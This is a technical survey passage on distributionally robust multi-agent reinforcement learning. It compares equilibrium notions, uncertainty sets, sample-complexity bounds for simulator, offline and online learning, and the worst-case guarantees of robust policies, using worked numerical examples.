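Let $M(a,b)=Q^+(a,b)+g(b)$. Adding $g(b)$ does not change how the max-player ranks its actions. The min-player's matrix is $Q^-=M+f(a)$, and adding $f(a)$ does not change how the min-player ranks its actions. The players can therefore find an equilibrium by solving the zero-sum game with matrix $M$.

Contamination sets with the same level $R$ for both players always pass this test, because the gap between $Q^-$ and $Q^+$ is constant. To prove this for a whole game, write out both backups at step $h$:

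$$Q_h^+=r_h+(1-R)\,\mathbb E_0[V_{h+1}^+]+R\min_{s'}V_{h+1}^+(s'),$$

$$Q_h^-=r_h+(1-R)\,\mathbb E_0[V_{h+1}^-]+R\max_{s'}V_{h+1}^-(s').$$

Suppose that $V_{h+1}^-(s)=V_{h+1}^+(s)+c_{h+1}$ in every state, which is true after the last step with $c_{H+1}=0$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

$$Q_h^--Q_h^+=c_{h+1}+R\big[\max_{s'}V_{h+1}^+(s')-\min_{s'}V_{h+1}^+(s')\big].$$

The right side, $c_h$, does not depend on the state or the actions. The players' payoffs $Q_h^+$ and $-Q_h^-$ therefore sum to $-c_h$ in every cell, so a linear program for $Q_h^+$ gives an equilibrium. The two players' values of this game also differ by $c_h$, so the assumption holds one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. The same equality holds in the discounted game.

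Two players with the same contamination level $R$ therefore both solve the nominal game with future rewards discounted by an extra factor of $1-R$ per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.05$, the discount factor falls to 0.9405, which shortens the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 100 steps to about 17.

Jiao and Li use this set, and their algorithm finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium in general and a robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The Nash result relies on the two players' scores having a constant sum. At a single stage, suppose each player draws its action independently from its marginal of $\pi$. Because $\pi$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player's best deviation gives at most its score under $\pi$, so the two best-deviation scores add up to at most $-c_h$. The scores under the independent mixtures also add up to $-c_h$, and each player's best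 deviation gives at least its score under them. Neither player can therefore gain by deviating, so the independent mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

The equal levels are essential. If the levels are $R^+$ and $R^-$, and $X$ is the nominal expectation of a final reward, the two matrices are $r+(1-R^+)X$ and $r+(1-R^-)X$, up to constants. When the levels differ, we can choose $r$ and $X$ to produce any two matrices, after rescaling them to fit the allowed range. Every general-sum game can therefore be written as a contamination game with unequal levels, so these games are PPAD-hard too.

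TV sets of equal radius $\sigma$ also give a constant gap if every nominal row puts probability at least $\sigma$ on both the most valuable and the least valuable state. Nature then moves exactly $\sigma$ of probability between these two states in every row, so the worst case lowers each player's expected value by the same amount after every pair of actions.

### Three pairs of policies in the worked example

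The stage game from the section on the players' assumptions fails both tests. With rows for the max-player's actions,

$$Q^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.2\\0.4&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^-=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.6\\0.6&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q^--Q^+=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.4\\0.2&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two gaps in the top row are equal, but the two in the bottom row are not, so the gap cannot be written as a sum $f(a)+g(b)$. The transitions in the top row all put probability at least 0.2 on both a win and a loss, but those in the bottom row do not.

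In this game each player's best action depends on the other's, and the best replies go round in a circle. If the max-player plays $a_1$, the min-player prefers $b_2$, to which the max-player replies with $a_2$, the min-player with $b_1$ and the max-player with $a_1$ again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, and each player's mixture has to make the *other* player indifferent. The max-player is indifferent under $Q^+$ when

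$$0.6\,q+0.2\,(1-q)=0.4,\quad\text{so } q=P(b_1)=0.5 .$$

The min-player is indifferent under $Q^-$ when

$$1.0\,p+0.6\,(1-p)=0.6\,p+0.7\,(1-p),\quad\text{so } p=P(a_1)=0.2 .$$

The inequalities for a coarse correlated equilibrium have only one solution here, the distribution in which the players use these two mixtures independently.

The security policies are not an equilibrium. Under them, the max-player always plays $a_2$ and the min-player plays $b_1$ with probability 0.2. A min-player who knows the max-player will play $a_2$ can lower its worst case from 0.68 to 0.60 by always playing $b_1$. The max-player would then want to switch to $a_1$.

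Li and colleagues describe a robust Nash equilibrium in the usual way, as a pair from which no player gains by deviating alone. But their formal condition is different:

$$\max_{\mu'}V_h^{+,\mu',\nu}(s)=V_h^{\star+}(s),\qquad \min_{\nu'}V_h^{-,\mu,\nu'}(s)=V_h^{\star-}(s).$$

The algorithm solves the zero-sum games $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ separately, so when the kernel is exact, $V^{\star+}$ and $V^{\star-}$ are the security values, which are 0.40 and 0.68 in the example. The condition then requires $\nu$ to be optimal for the minimising player in $Q^+$ and $\mu$ to be optimal for the maximising player in $Q^-$, and the algorithm returns such a pair. In the example, these pairs have $P(a_1)=0.2$ and any $P(b_1)$ from 0 to 0.5.

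The robust Nash equilibrium is at one end of this range. At the other end, the min-player never plays $b_1$, and the max-player can raise its worst case from 0.36 to 0.40 by switching to $a_2$. The table compares this pair with the other two. A player's guarantee is its worst case over all opponent strategies and all kernels in its uncertainty set.

| | $P(a_1)$ | $P(b_1)$ | Max-player's gain from switching | Min-player's gain from switching | Max-player's guarantee | Min-player's guarantee |
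|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security policies | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Robust Nash equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| One pair allowed by Li and colleagues | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

When both players follow the equilibrium, their worst-case scores are 0.40 and 0.68, the same as their security values. The equilibrium mixtures guarantee less than the security values because they protect a player only if the opponent also follows the equilibrium. Each player also has to know the other's uncertainty set to compute the equilibrium, but not to compute a security policy.

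The condition of Li and colleagues requires the min-player's $\nu$ to keep the max-player's worst-case score at or below the max-player's security value, and the max-player's $\mu$ to keep the min-player's worst-case payment at or above the min-player's security value. Without uncertainty, the two security values coincide and the condition is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. With separate worst cases, neither this condition nor robust Nash equilibrium implies the other. In the matching game, $(a_1,b_1)$ is a robust Nash equilibrium that violates the condition, because the max-player gets 0.50 there, above its security value of 0.42.

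The two notions overlap when the optimal mixtures in $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ use every action, since each player's policy then makes the other indifferent among its actions. They cannot be the same in general. If every pair that meets the condition were a robust Nash equilibrium, the algorithm would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time, because it finds such a pair with linear programs.

The algorithm's pairing makes sense when the only uncertainty comes from limited data. Without uncertainty sets, $Q^-$ is a cautious estimate for the max-player because the algorithm subtracts a penalty for missing data from it. With uncertainty sets, $Q^-$ is also computed using the kernel that is best for the max-player. A max-player who wants protection from a wrong model should therefore take $\mu$ from $Q^+$, with the data penalty subtracted, and a min-player should take $\nu$ from $Q^-$, with the penalty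 added.

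## How much data is needed when the nominal model must be learned?

The previous sections treat the nominal kernel $P^0$ as known. In practice the players have only samples from it, so they solve the game around an estimate $\hat P^0$. This adds an estimation error, which shrinks as they collect more data. The radius $\sigma$ does not depend on the amount of data, because it describes how far the environment in which the players will act may lie from $P^0$.

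A *sample complexity* bound is a number of observed transitions that is enough for an algorithm to return, with high probability, policies from which no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. The bounds below omit constant and logarithmic factors and use $D=\min\{H,1/\sigma\}$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest of the players' radii.

The amount of data needed depends on how the data are collected. With a simulator, the learner can sample any state and pair of actions. A fixed dataset contains only what its collectors tried. Players who learn by playing see only the states they reach.

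### Why one sampled transition is not enough

Ordinary learning algorithms can update from a single transition because the reward plus the value of the next state equals the correct Q-value on average. This does not work for the robust backup, because it is not linear in the nominal row.

Yue Wang's *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which next states are worth 0 or 1 and the total variation (TV) radius is 1/2. The max-player has chosen an action, and the opponent is equally likely to play $b_1$ or $b_2$. After $b_1$ the next state is always worth 0, and after $b_2$ it is always worth 1.

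The backup after $b_1$ is 0. After $b_2$, nature moves half of the probability to the bad state, so the backup is 1/2. The max-player's robust payoff is the average, 1/4. A learner who ignored the opponent's action would see the good and bad states half the time each. Nature can move all of the good state's probability to the bad state, so the backup of this averaged row is 0.

With the same numbers, no rule that uses a single next state can give the correct backup on average for every row. Suppose a rule assigns the estimate $g_0$ to a bad next state and $g_1$ to a good one. It needs $g_0=0$ to be right on average after $b_1$, and $g_1=1/2$ to be right on average after $b_2$. Its average on the half-and-half row is then 1/4, but the correct backup there is 0.

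The natural alternative is to draw $n$ next states from one row and compute the robust backup of their observed frequencies. On the half-and-half row this estimate is too high on average, by 0.25 with one sample, 0.125 with two and about 0.02 with a hundred. Wang proves that the average error always has this sign for the max-player, and that it is at most

$$\frac{\max V-\min V}{4\sqrt n}.$$

Random errors in the observed transition frequencies can make good states look more or less common than they are. Making them look less common lowers the worst-case estimate by less than making them look more common raises it, because nature can already use its budget to make good states rarer. The max-player's worst-case estimate is therefore slightly optimistic on average, and the same argument with the roles reversed shows that the min-player's estimate is optimistic for the min-player.

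The backup minus $\min V$ is a sum over thresholds $\tau$, where each term is the probability that the next state's value exceeds $\min V+\tau$, minus $\sigma$, or 0 if that difference is negative. Each term depends on only one probability, which $n$ samples estimate with an average error of at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$, however many states there are, so the bound does not contain the number of states $S$. Estimating the whole row of transition probabilities to the same accuracy would take more samples as $S$ grows.

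### Sampling every row from a simulator

Shi and colleagues estimate every row separately and then solve the estimated game. Their algorithm is called distributionally robust Nash value iteration (DR-NVI).

1. For every step, state and pair of actions, draw $N$ next states from the simulator.
2. Use the observed frequencies as the estimated nominal kernel $\hat P^0$.
3. Solve the estimated game backward from the last step, as if $\hat P^0$ were exact, with a routine that finds a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium at every state.

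The result is an exact robust equilibrium of the estimated game. It can fail in the real one for only two reasons. The estimated game may misjudge what a player earns by following the policies, or what it could earn by deviating from them. Shi and colleagues bound each error by a multiple of $H\sqrt{D/N}$, for all policies at once. About $H^2D/\epsilon^2$ samples per row are then enough. With $H\cdot S\cdot AB$ rows, where $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, the total is

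$$\frac{S\,H^3\,AB\,D}{\epsilon^2}.$$

For more than two players, the product of all the action counts replaces $AB$.

The factor $D$ falls as the radius grows. In a game of $H$ steps, the total reward from a good state can exceed that from a bad state by as much as $H$. With a TV radius of $\sigma$, nature can send the game to the same worst state with probability $\sigma$ from any state, so the starting state matters for only about $1/\sigma$ steps. More exactly, the range of the robust values at one step is at most 1 plus $(1-\sigma)$ times the range at the next step, so it never exceeds $1/\sigma$.

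A smaller range makes values easier to estimate. Adding up the errors of the $H$ steps would give a bound of $H^2D^2$ samples per row. The proof gets a smaller bound by tracking variances. Values cannot vary a lot at every step of the same game, so the variances along a trajectory add up to about $HD$ instead of $HD^2$.

For an ordinary Markov game sampled in the same way, Shi and colleagues quote a best known bound of $SH^4AB/\epsilon^2$. The robust bound is the same when $\sigma$ is below about $1/H$, and smaller by a factor of $\sigma H$ when it is above. Robustness therefore requires no extra data here and can reduce the amount needed. The drawback is that a large radius makes the robust values flatter, because nature is then assumed to often wipe out whatever advantage a player has built up.

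For a game with 1,000 states, ten actions per player, 100 steps, a radius of 0.2 and a target error of 1 out of a possible 100, $D=5$ and the formula gives 50,000 samples per row, or $5\times10^{11}$ in total. The constants in the proof would multiply this by more than a thousand. These guarantees are for the worst possible game, and an actual game may need far fewer samples.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in most respects. For some games, any method that fixes its sampling plan in advance fails with probability at least 1/8 if it has fewer than a small constant times

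$$\frac{S\,H^3\,\max\{A,B\}\,D}{\epsilon^2}$$

samples. The two bounds agree on $S$, $H$, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$. They differ in the actions, where the upper bound has the product and the lower bound only the larger count. With a single decision-maker the counts coincide, so DR-NVI is optimal there up to logarithmic factors. With ten actions each, a factor of 10 remains open for this algorithm.

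The bound limits the number of samples, not computing time, so finding a Nash equilibrium in step 3 can still be PPAD-hard when each player has its own worst case. The estimation error is small for every pair of policies at once, so the same samples are also enough for the shared-payoff model.

### Avoiding the product of action counts

With two players, the number of joint actions $AB$ is often small enough to handle. It grows exponentially with the number of players, a problem known as the *curse of multiagency*. Five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions per state. Algorithms for ordinary Markov games avoid this growth by letting each player learn about its own actions while the others play. This relies on a single sampled transition giving an unbiased estimate of the Bellman backup, which no longer holds for robust backups.

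Jiao and Li change the uncertainty set to a contamination set. The backup is then linear in the nominal transition probabilities, so a single sampled next state $s'$ gives an unbiased estimate of it, $(1-R)V(s')+R\min V$.

Their algorithm works backward through the steps and runs $K$ rounds at each one. In a round, each player considers each of its own actions in every state, draws the opponent's action from the opponent's current policy, and samples one next state. It averages the resulting estimates into a Q-value for its own action. It then shifts its policy towards actions with high averages, using weights that grow exponentially with the Q-value. After the last round, the algorithm adds a small bonus to the estimated values, so that they are unlikely to fall below what the best deviation would earn. The total is

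$$\frac{S\,H^3\,(A+B)\,D}{\epsilon^2},$$

with $R$ in place of $\sigma$ in $D$. In the game above this is $10^{11}$, a fifth of the figure for DR-NVI. Jiao and Li prove a lower bound with $\max\{A,B\}$ in place of $A+B$, so for two players the result is optimal apart from logarithmic factors. It also holds for every accuracy from 0 to $H$, whereas the bound for DR-NVI requires $\epsilon\le\sqrt D$.

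For two opposed players, the algorithm returns a robust Nash equilibrium. This result covers only a narrow case, because when both players have the same level $R$, the learner is solving an ordinary zero-sum game with a shorter effective horizon.

Another approach keeps the TV distance but changes the centre of the uncertainty set. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) averages the nominal rows over the other players' actions first and then lets nature perturb the average. In the example with next-state values 0 and 1, the max-player's payoff becomes 0 instead of 1/4. The paper's bound is $SH^6(A+B)D/\epsilon^4$. The uncertainty set now depends on how the opponents play, so this bound is for a different game from the original.

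Ma and colleagues keep the same uncertainty sets but limit their radius. As Jiao and Li describe the result, it covers radii up to $\epsilon/(SH^2)$, and larger radii only with a sample size that depends on the smallest transition probability. In the running example, $\epsilon/(SH^2)$ is $10^{-7}$. A radius this small protects against very little. By the earlier bound on the effect of a wrong kernel, $\sigma H(H-1)/2$, nature can then change a player's total by at most $\epsilon/(2S)$, so any accurate solution of the nominal game is already robust to the required accuracy.

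Wang solves the original problem, with TV sets of any radius around each row. The method uses a batch of samples instead of one. It runs backward through the steps and repeats the following round $T$ times at each state.

1. Each player draws an action from its current mixture.
2. The learner samples $n$ next states, all from the row of the pair of actions that the players drew.
3. Each player computes the robust backup of this batch, using its own radius and its own next-step values, and adds its reward.
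4. Each player adjusts the weight of the action it has just played.

All players can use the same batch of samples, because each can evaluate the same next states in its own way. The algorithm samples only the rows that the players' choices lead to, so it does not need a table of all joint actions. To play the learned policy, a mediator secretly picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and has each player use its mixture from that round. The players' actions are then correlated, and the result is a robust coarse correlated equilibrium.

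Errors add up over $H$ steps, so each step must be accurate to about $\epsilon/H$. That takes about $A_{\max}H^2D^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Bringing the bias down to the same level takes a batch of about $H^2D^2/\epsilon^2$. Multiplying the two, over all states and steps, gives

$$\frac{S\,A_{\max}\,H^5D^4}{\epsilon^4}.$$

Without uncertainty, a batch of one is enough, and the second factor disappears. Estimators that draw a random number of samples can remove the bias altogether, but Wang notes that an early version required an infinite expected number of samples.

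The batches require many samples. Wang calculates that the new bound is better than the one for DR-NVI only when the product of the action counts, divided by the largest count, exceeds $H^2D^3/\epsilon^2$, which is 1.25 million in the running example. With two players the ratio is the smaller player's number of actions, so DR-NVI has the better guarantee in almost any two-player game. With ten actions per player, the batch method has the better bound once there are at least eight players. Its solution is also weaker, because a coarse correlated equilibrium needs a mediator.

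### Learning from a fixed dataset

Often no simulator is available, and the players have only a record of past games. Li and colleagues consider a record of $K$ independent episodes that a pair of *behaviour policies* generated under the nominal kernel. Whether this record is enough depends on which actions the behaviour policies took and in which states.

Data that cover only the equilibrium are not enough. Suppose one move remains, and the data contain only the pair $(a_1,b_1)$, with which the first player wins half the time. If the first player would win 20% of the time with $(a_2,b_1)$ and 80% with $(a_1,b_2)$, then $(a_1,b_1)$ is an equilibrium. If the first player would instead win 90% of the time with $(a_2,b_1)$, it is not. The data have the same distribution in both games, so they cannot show whether $(a_1,b_1)$ is an equilibrium.

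The data must therefore cover every *unilateral* deviation, in which one player follows its equilibrium policy and the other plays any policy. In a matrix game with a pure equilibrium, these deviations are the $A+B-1$ of the $AB$ cells that lie in the equilibrium row or column. In the robust version, the data must also cover the states that these policies could reach under the other kernels in the uncertainty set, even though the nominal kernel generated all the data.

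Blanchet and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism Is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with poor coverage by being pessimistic twice. Their method first collects all the nominal kernels that are statistically compatible with the data, in a set $\hat{\mathcal P}$. It then scores a pair of policies for the max-player by

$$\inf_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\ \inf_{P'\in\,\mathcal U^\sigma(P)}V_1^{\mu,\nu,P'}(s_1).$$

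The outer infimum covers the lack of data, and the inner one covers the difference between the nominal environment and the real one.

In the earlier stage game, estimation error and nature's shift both lower the expected score of $(a_2,b_1)$. Suppose that this pair led to a draw in all 20 recorded games. With 95% confidence, the true chance of a loss is below 14%. If it is 14%, the expected score is 0.43 instead of 0.5. Nature then moves another 0.2 of probability from draw to loss, which lowers the expected score to 0.33. A method that treated the observed frequencies as exact would compute 0.40.

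For two-player zero-sum games, Li and colleagues report a bound of $C_{\mathrm r}H^5S^2AB/\epsilon^2$, where $C_{\mathrm r}$ measures how poorly the data cover the relevant play. The bound grows with the square of the number of states and does not improve at larger radii.

The paper's own algorithm, RTZ-VI-LCB (value iteration with lower confidence bounds in robust two-player zero-sum games), replaces the search over compatible kernels with a penalty on each entry of the Q-functions. It first subsamples the data in two stages, because transitions from the same episode depend on one another. It then estimates $\hat P^0$ by counting the remaining transitions, with a uniform row for any combination of state and actions that never occurs. Working backward, it computes the robust Q-functions $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ around this estimate, adds the penalty to $Q^+$, subtracts it from $Q^-$, and solves each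 as a zero-sum game.

The penalty has the *Bernstein* form, named after an inequality that uses the variance of a quantity as well as its range. For an entry with $N$ observations it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P^0}(V)}{N}}+\frac{H}{N}.$$

A penalty based only on the range would be about $H/\sqrt N$. Suppose next-state values run from 0 to 100, and a row with 1,000 observations leads to the best state 99.9% of the time and otherwise to the worst. The range-based penalty is about 3.2. The standard deviation is also about 3.2, but the Bernstein formula divides it by $\sqrt{1000}$ to get 0.1, and the second term adds another 0.1, for a total of about 0.2. The method therefore penalizes nearly predictable transitions much less, which the variance argument that saved a factor of $D$ for DR-NVI requires.

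For each step, state and pair of actions, the coverage coefficient $C^\star_{\mathrm r}$ compares how often the game would reach that combination with how often the data did. The first frequency is computed with one player using its optimal robust policy, the other player using any policy, and nature choosing any kernel in the uncertainty set. The coefficient is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second, after *clipping* the first at $1/(S(A+B))$. Because of the clipping, a combination that such play visits more often than this needs no more data than one it visits exactly this often.

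The number of samples that RTZ-VI-LCB needs is

$$\frac{C^\star_{\mathrm r}\,S\,(A+B)\,H^4}{\epsilon^2}\;f(\sigma^+,\sigma^-,H),$$

where $f$ is the smallest of $H$ and the two values of $\big(H\sigma-1+(1-\sigma)^H\big)/\sigma^2$ at $\sigma=\sigma^+$ and $\sigma=\sigma^-$. The expression looks as if it rewards larger radii, as $D$ does for DR-NVI, but it hardly does. The fraction falls from $H(H-1)/2$ at a radius near 0 to $H-1$ at a radius of 1. For games of more than two steps, $f$ therefore always lies between $H-1$ and $H$, and the bound is in effect $C^\star_{\mathrm r}S(A+B)H^5/\epsilon^2$ at every radius.

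The lower bound of Li and colleagues does depend on the radius. In the present notation it is

$$\frac{C^\star_{\mathrm r}\,S\,(A+B)\,H^3D}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The bounds scale the same way with the numbers of states and actions, which is what the paper means by optimality. They differ by a factor of $H^2/D$, which is $H$ when the radius is tiny and 2,000 in the example with 100 steps and a radius of 0.2.

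The sample count can still scale with the product $AB$, even though the bound contains the sum $A+B$. Suppose the behaviour policies visit all states and pairs of actions equally often, each with frequency $1/(SAB)$. Clipping caps the numerator of the coefficient at $1/(S(A+B))$, so the coefficient is at most $AB/(A+B)$. Multiplying this by $S(A+B)$ gives $SAB$, the same count as for a simulator that samples every row. The sum helps when the data concentrate on play near the equilibrium, as a dataset from competent opponents may well do.

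Li and colleagues ran the algorithm on a game with 50 states, two actions per player and 100 steps, and averaged over 100 random seeds. In theory, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic scales. The fitted slope was −0.4877. At that slope, ten times the data cuts the error to about 33% of its former size, against a predicted 32%. This is good evidence for the predicted dependence on $\epsilon$, but the experiment doesn't test how the required sample size grows with the number of states, the number of actions, the horizon or the radius.

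The guarantee is for the solution condition that Li and colleagues use, not for a robust Nash equilibrium.

### Learning by playing

Online learners collect their own data by playing the nominal game for $K$ episodes and choosing new policies after each one. They try to minimize *regret*, the total over all episodes of what the players lose by not yet knowing the solution. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if regret grows like $\sqrt K$, but not if it grows in proportion to $K$.

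With a robust objective, the second case can be unavoidable. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* proves this for a single decision-maker, and the same is true of a game where the min-player has only one action. The difficulty comes from states that the nominal game never visits.

A machine earns 1 per step while running and 0 while down. Under the nominal kernel, a running machine never fails. If it were down, one of two buttons would restart it and the other would do nothing, but nobody knows which. The game lasts three steps and starts with the machine running. The TV radius is 0.2, so nature can make the machine fail with probability 0.2 at each transition.

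The robust value is 2.60 for a player who knows the right button and 2.44 for one who would press the wrong one. The learner practises in the nominal environment, where the machine always runs, so its data are the same whichever button works, even after a million episodes. The best it can do is toss a coin, which leaves it 0.08 below the optimal robust value in every episode. A fixed dataset from the nominal environment also lacks information about which button works, and its coverage coefficient would be infinite.

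The usual repair is to assume that the lowest value at every step is zero. An easy way to meet this *vanishing minimal value* condition is to have a failure state from which no reward ever follows. In the example, add a state in which the machine is broken beyond repair. Nature now always prefers to send the game there, and the robust value is 2.44 whichever button the player would press. In general, when $\min V=0$, the TV backup becomes

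$$\max_\alpha\big\{\mathbb E_0\big[[V]_\alpha\big]-\sigma\alpha\big\},$$

where $[V]_\alpha$ is the value function clipped at $\alpha$. This depends only on next states that the nominal kernel produces, so playing the nominal game can reveal it.

When the two players have separate worst cases, they need more than one such state. The min-player's nature sends the game to the state with the highest value, so its backup is learnable if there is a state where the max-player receives the full reward of 1 at every remaining step. A game that also has a state where the max-player receives 0 at every remaining step meets the requirement for both players.

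Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets partly avoid this problem, because nature cannot create transitions that the nominal kernel rules out, but rare transitions are still a difficulty. With a KL radius of 0.08, nature can raise the probability of a single bad outcome from one in a million to about 1%. A learner needs about a million tries to see that outcome once and find out what follows it. Bounds for KL sets therefore tend to get worse as the smallest positive transition probability falls.

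Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study games with both TV and KL sets under assumptions of this kind. They use an optimistic version of Nash value iteration, which adds a bonus to rarely tried pairs of actions so that the players explore them. Wang reports that the regret bounds grow with the product of the action counts and come with a lower bound of order $\sqrt{K\prod_iA_i}$ for robust Nash equilibria. The product is less surprising for Nash equilibria, because learning one can take exponentially many samples in the number of players even without uncertainty.

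Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, handle games with too many states to visit one by one. They assume a factor model with $d$ factors, which nature perturbs. They show that the impossibility result carries over to this setting, and again assume a vanishing minimal value. Under a further condition on the blending weights, their algorithm learns a robust coarse correlated equilibrium with regret of order

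$$d\,H\,D\,\sqrt K .$$

The number of states and the number of joint actions do not appear. The average loss falls below $\epsilon$ after about $(dHD/\epsilon)^2$ episodes.

### Fitting the dual variables

In large games most rows occur at most once in the data, so neither counting nor batches will work. Zhou and Wei use the dual form of the backup instead. For fixed dual variables, the dual objective is an ordinary expectation under the nominal row, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. The nonlinearity comes only from maximising over the dual variables afterwards.

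Zhou and Wei therefore fit the dual variables as functions of the state and both actions, instead of searching for the best ones row by row. They choose the functions that maximise the average one-sample objective over all the data. If the class of functions is rich enough to contain the best dual variables for every row, this gives the same answer as the row-by-row search. They then use regression to fit the Q-function to the reward plus the one-sample objective at the fitted variables. On average, poorly fitted variables can only lower the estimate, because any choice of dual variables gives a lower bound on the backup.

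The example from the start of this section shows why the functions must depend on both actions. The TV dual has one variable, the clipping level $\alpha$. With a separate level for each opposing action, the best choices are $\alpha=0$ after $b_1$ and $\alpha=1$ after $b_2$. The backups are 0 and 1/2, which average to the correct 1/4. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ must share one level, the average objective is $\tfrac12\alpha-\tfrac12\alpha=0$ for every $\alpha$, which is the backup of the averaged row.

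Zhou and Wei work in the shared-payoff model and bound a *one-sided* regret, which counts only the max-player's shortfall from the value of the game. A bound on this regret does not certify an equilibrium. In the earlier stage game, the shared payoffs have rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4), and the value is 0.40. If the players choose $(a_2,b_1)$ in every episode, the max-player gets 0.40 each time, and would get 0.40 against any other reply, so its shortfall is always zero. But $(a_2,b_1)$ is not an equilibrium, because the max-player could switch to $a_1$ and get 0.60.

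A bound certifies an equilibrium only if it covers the most that each player could gain by switching policies. A small one-sided regret gives no information about the quality of the min-player's policy. If the regret counts only payoffs against the opponent the learner happened to meet, it gives little information about the max-player's policy either. For example, a max-player who always plays $a_1$ against an opponent who always plays $b_1$ earns 0.60 and appears to beat the value of the game, but $a_1$ guarantees only 0.20.

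### The bounds side by side

The table uses $\prod A_i$, $\sum A_i$ and $A_{\max}$ for the product, the sum and the largest of the players' action counts. Each player has its own worst case except in the last row, where both share one. Entries for online play bound the regret over $K$ episodes, and the other entries are sample counts.

| Work | Data | Uncertainty set | Solution | Upper bound | Lower bound |
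|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Simulator | TV | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod A_i/\epsilon^2$ | $SH^3DA_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Jiao and Li | Simulator | Contamination, one level for all | Coarse correlated; Nash for two opposed players | $SH^3D\sum A_i/\epsilon^2$ | $SH^3DA_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Simulator | TV around rows averaged over opponents | Coarse correlated | $SH^6D\sum A_i/\epsilon^4$ | – |
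| Wang | Simulator | TV | Coarse correlated | $SA_{\max}H^5D^4/\epsilon^4$ | – |
| Blanchet and colleagues | Dataset | TV | Nash | $C_{\mathrm r}H^5S^2AB/\epsilon^2$ | – |
| Li and colleagues | Dataset | TV | Their own condition | $C^\star_{\mathrm r}S(A+B)H^5/\epsilon^2$ | $C^\star_{\mathrm r}S(A+B)H^3D/\epsilon^2$ |
| Farhat and colleagues | Online play | TV or KL | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | Grows with $\prod A_i$ | $\sqrt{K\prod A_i}$ for Nash |
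| Zheng and Lin | Online play | Factor model | Coarse correlated | $dHD\sqrt K$ | – |
| Zhou and Wei | Online play | Divergence sets, through the dual | None certified | Max-player's shortfall only | – |

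## Do the resulting policies hold up when the model is wrong?

A robust policy has a performance guarantee if the true kernel lies in the uncertainty set, but it gives up some performance if the nominal kernel is correct. Both the guarantee and the loss can be computed exactly in small games. Experimental results so far are more mixed.

### The guarantee

Let $\mu^\star$ be the max-player's security policy, which plays an optimal mixture of the stage game $Q_h^{\star+}$ at every step and state. If every row of the true kernel $P$ belongs to the max-player's uncertainty set, then for every policy $\nu$ of the min-player

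$$V_h^{\mu^\star,\nu,P}(s)\;\ge\;V_h^{\star+}(s)\qquad\text{at every step and state.}$$

The proof works backward from the end of the game, where both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds at step $h+1$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}V_h^{\mu^\star,\nu,P}(s)&\ge\sum_{a,b}\mu_h^\star(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\star+}(s')\Big]\\&\ge\sum_{a,b}\mu_h^\star(a\mid s)\,\nu_h(b\mid s)\,Q_h^{\star+}(s,a,b)\;\ge\;V_h^{\star+}(s).\end{aligned}$$

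The first inequality uses the claim at step $h+1$. The second holds because the true row is in the set, so the average under it is at least the infimum. The third holds because $\mu^\star$ is optimal in the stage game, so it guarantees at least the game's value against any mixture the min-player uses.

The argument handles one step at a time, so the guarantee holds even if the true kernel changes from step to step and the opponent remembers the whole history. It also holds whatever the opponent believes about the transitions. But it covers only the expected total, so a single game can still end badly.

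The robust Nash equilibrium of the separate-sets model has no such guarantee. In the worked example, the max-player's equilibrium policy is the same as the nominal one and guarantees only 0.36.

### When the true kernel lies outside the set

Suppose each row of the true kernel is within a total variation (TV) distance $\delta$ of some row in the set. For a TV ball, $\delta$ is the excess over the radius, so a true row at distance 0.21 from the nominal one has $\delta=0.01$ when $\sigma=0.2$. Only the second inequality in the proof changes. Moving $\delta$ of probability can lower an average of $V_{h+1}^{\star+}$ by at most $\delta$ times the range of that function, so

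$$V_1^{\mu^\star,\nu,P}(s)\;\ge\;V_1^{\star+}(s)-\delta\sum_{h=2}^{H}\Big(\max_{s'}V_h^{\star+}(s')-\min_{s'}V_h^{\star+}(s')\Big)\;\ge\;V_1^{\star+}(s)-\delta\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The last bound is weak in long games. With 100 steps and $\delta=0.01$, it allows a loss of 49.5 out of a possible 100. The first bound can be much better because, as Shi and colleagues prove, the range of the robust values never exceeds $1/\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.2$ the range is at most 5, and the possible loss falls to 4.85. A policy designed for a fairly large radius therefore degrades slowly when the true kernel lies just outside the set, although its guaranteed value starts lower.

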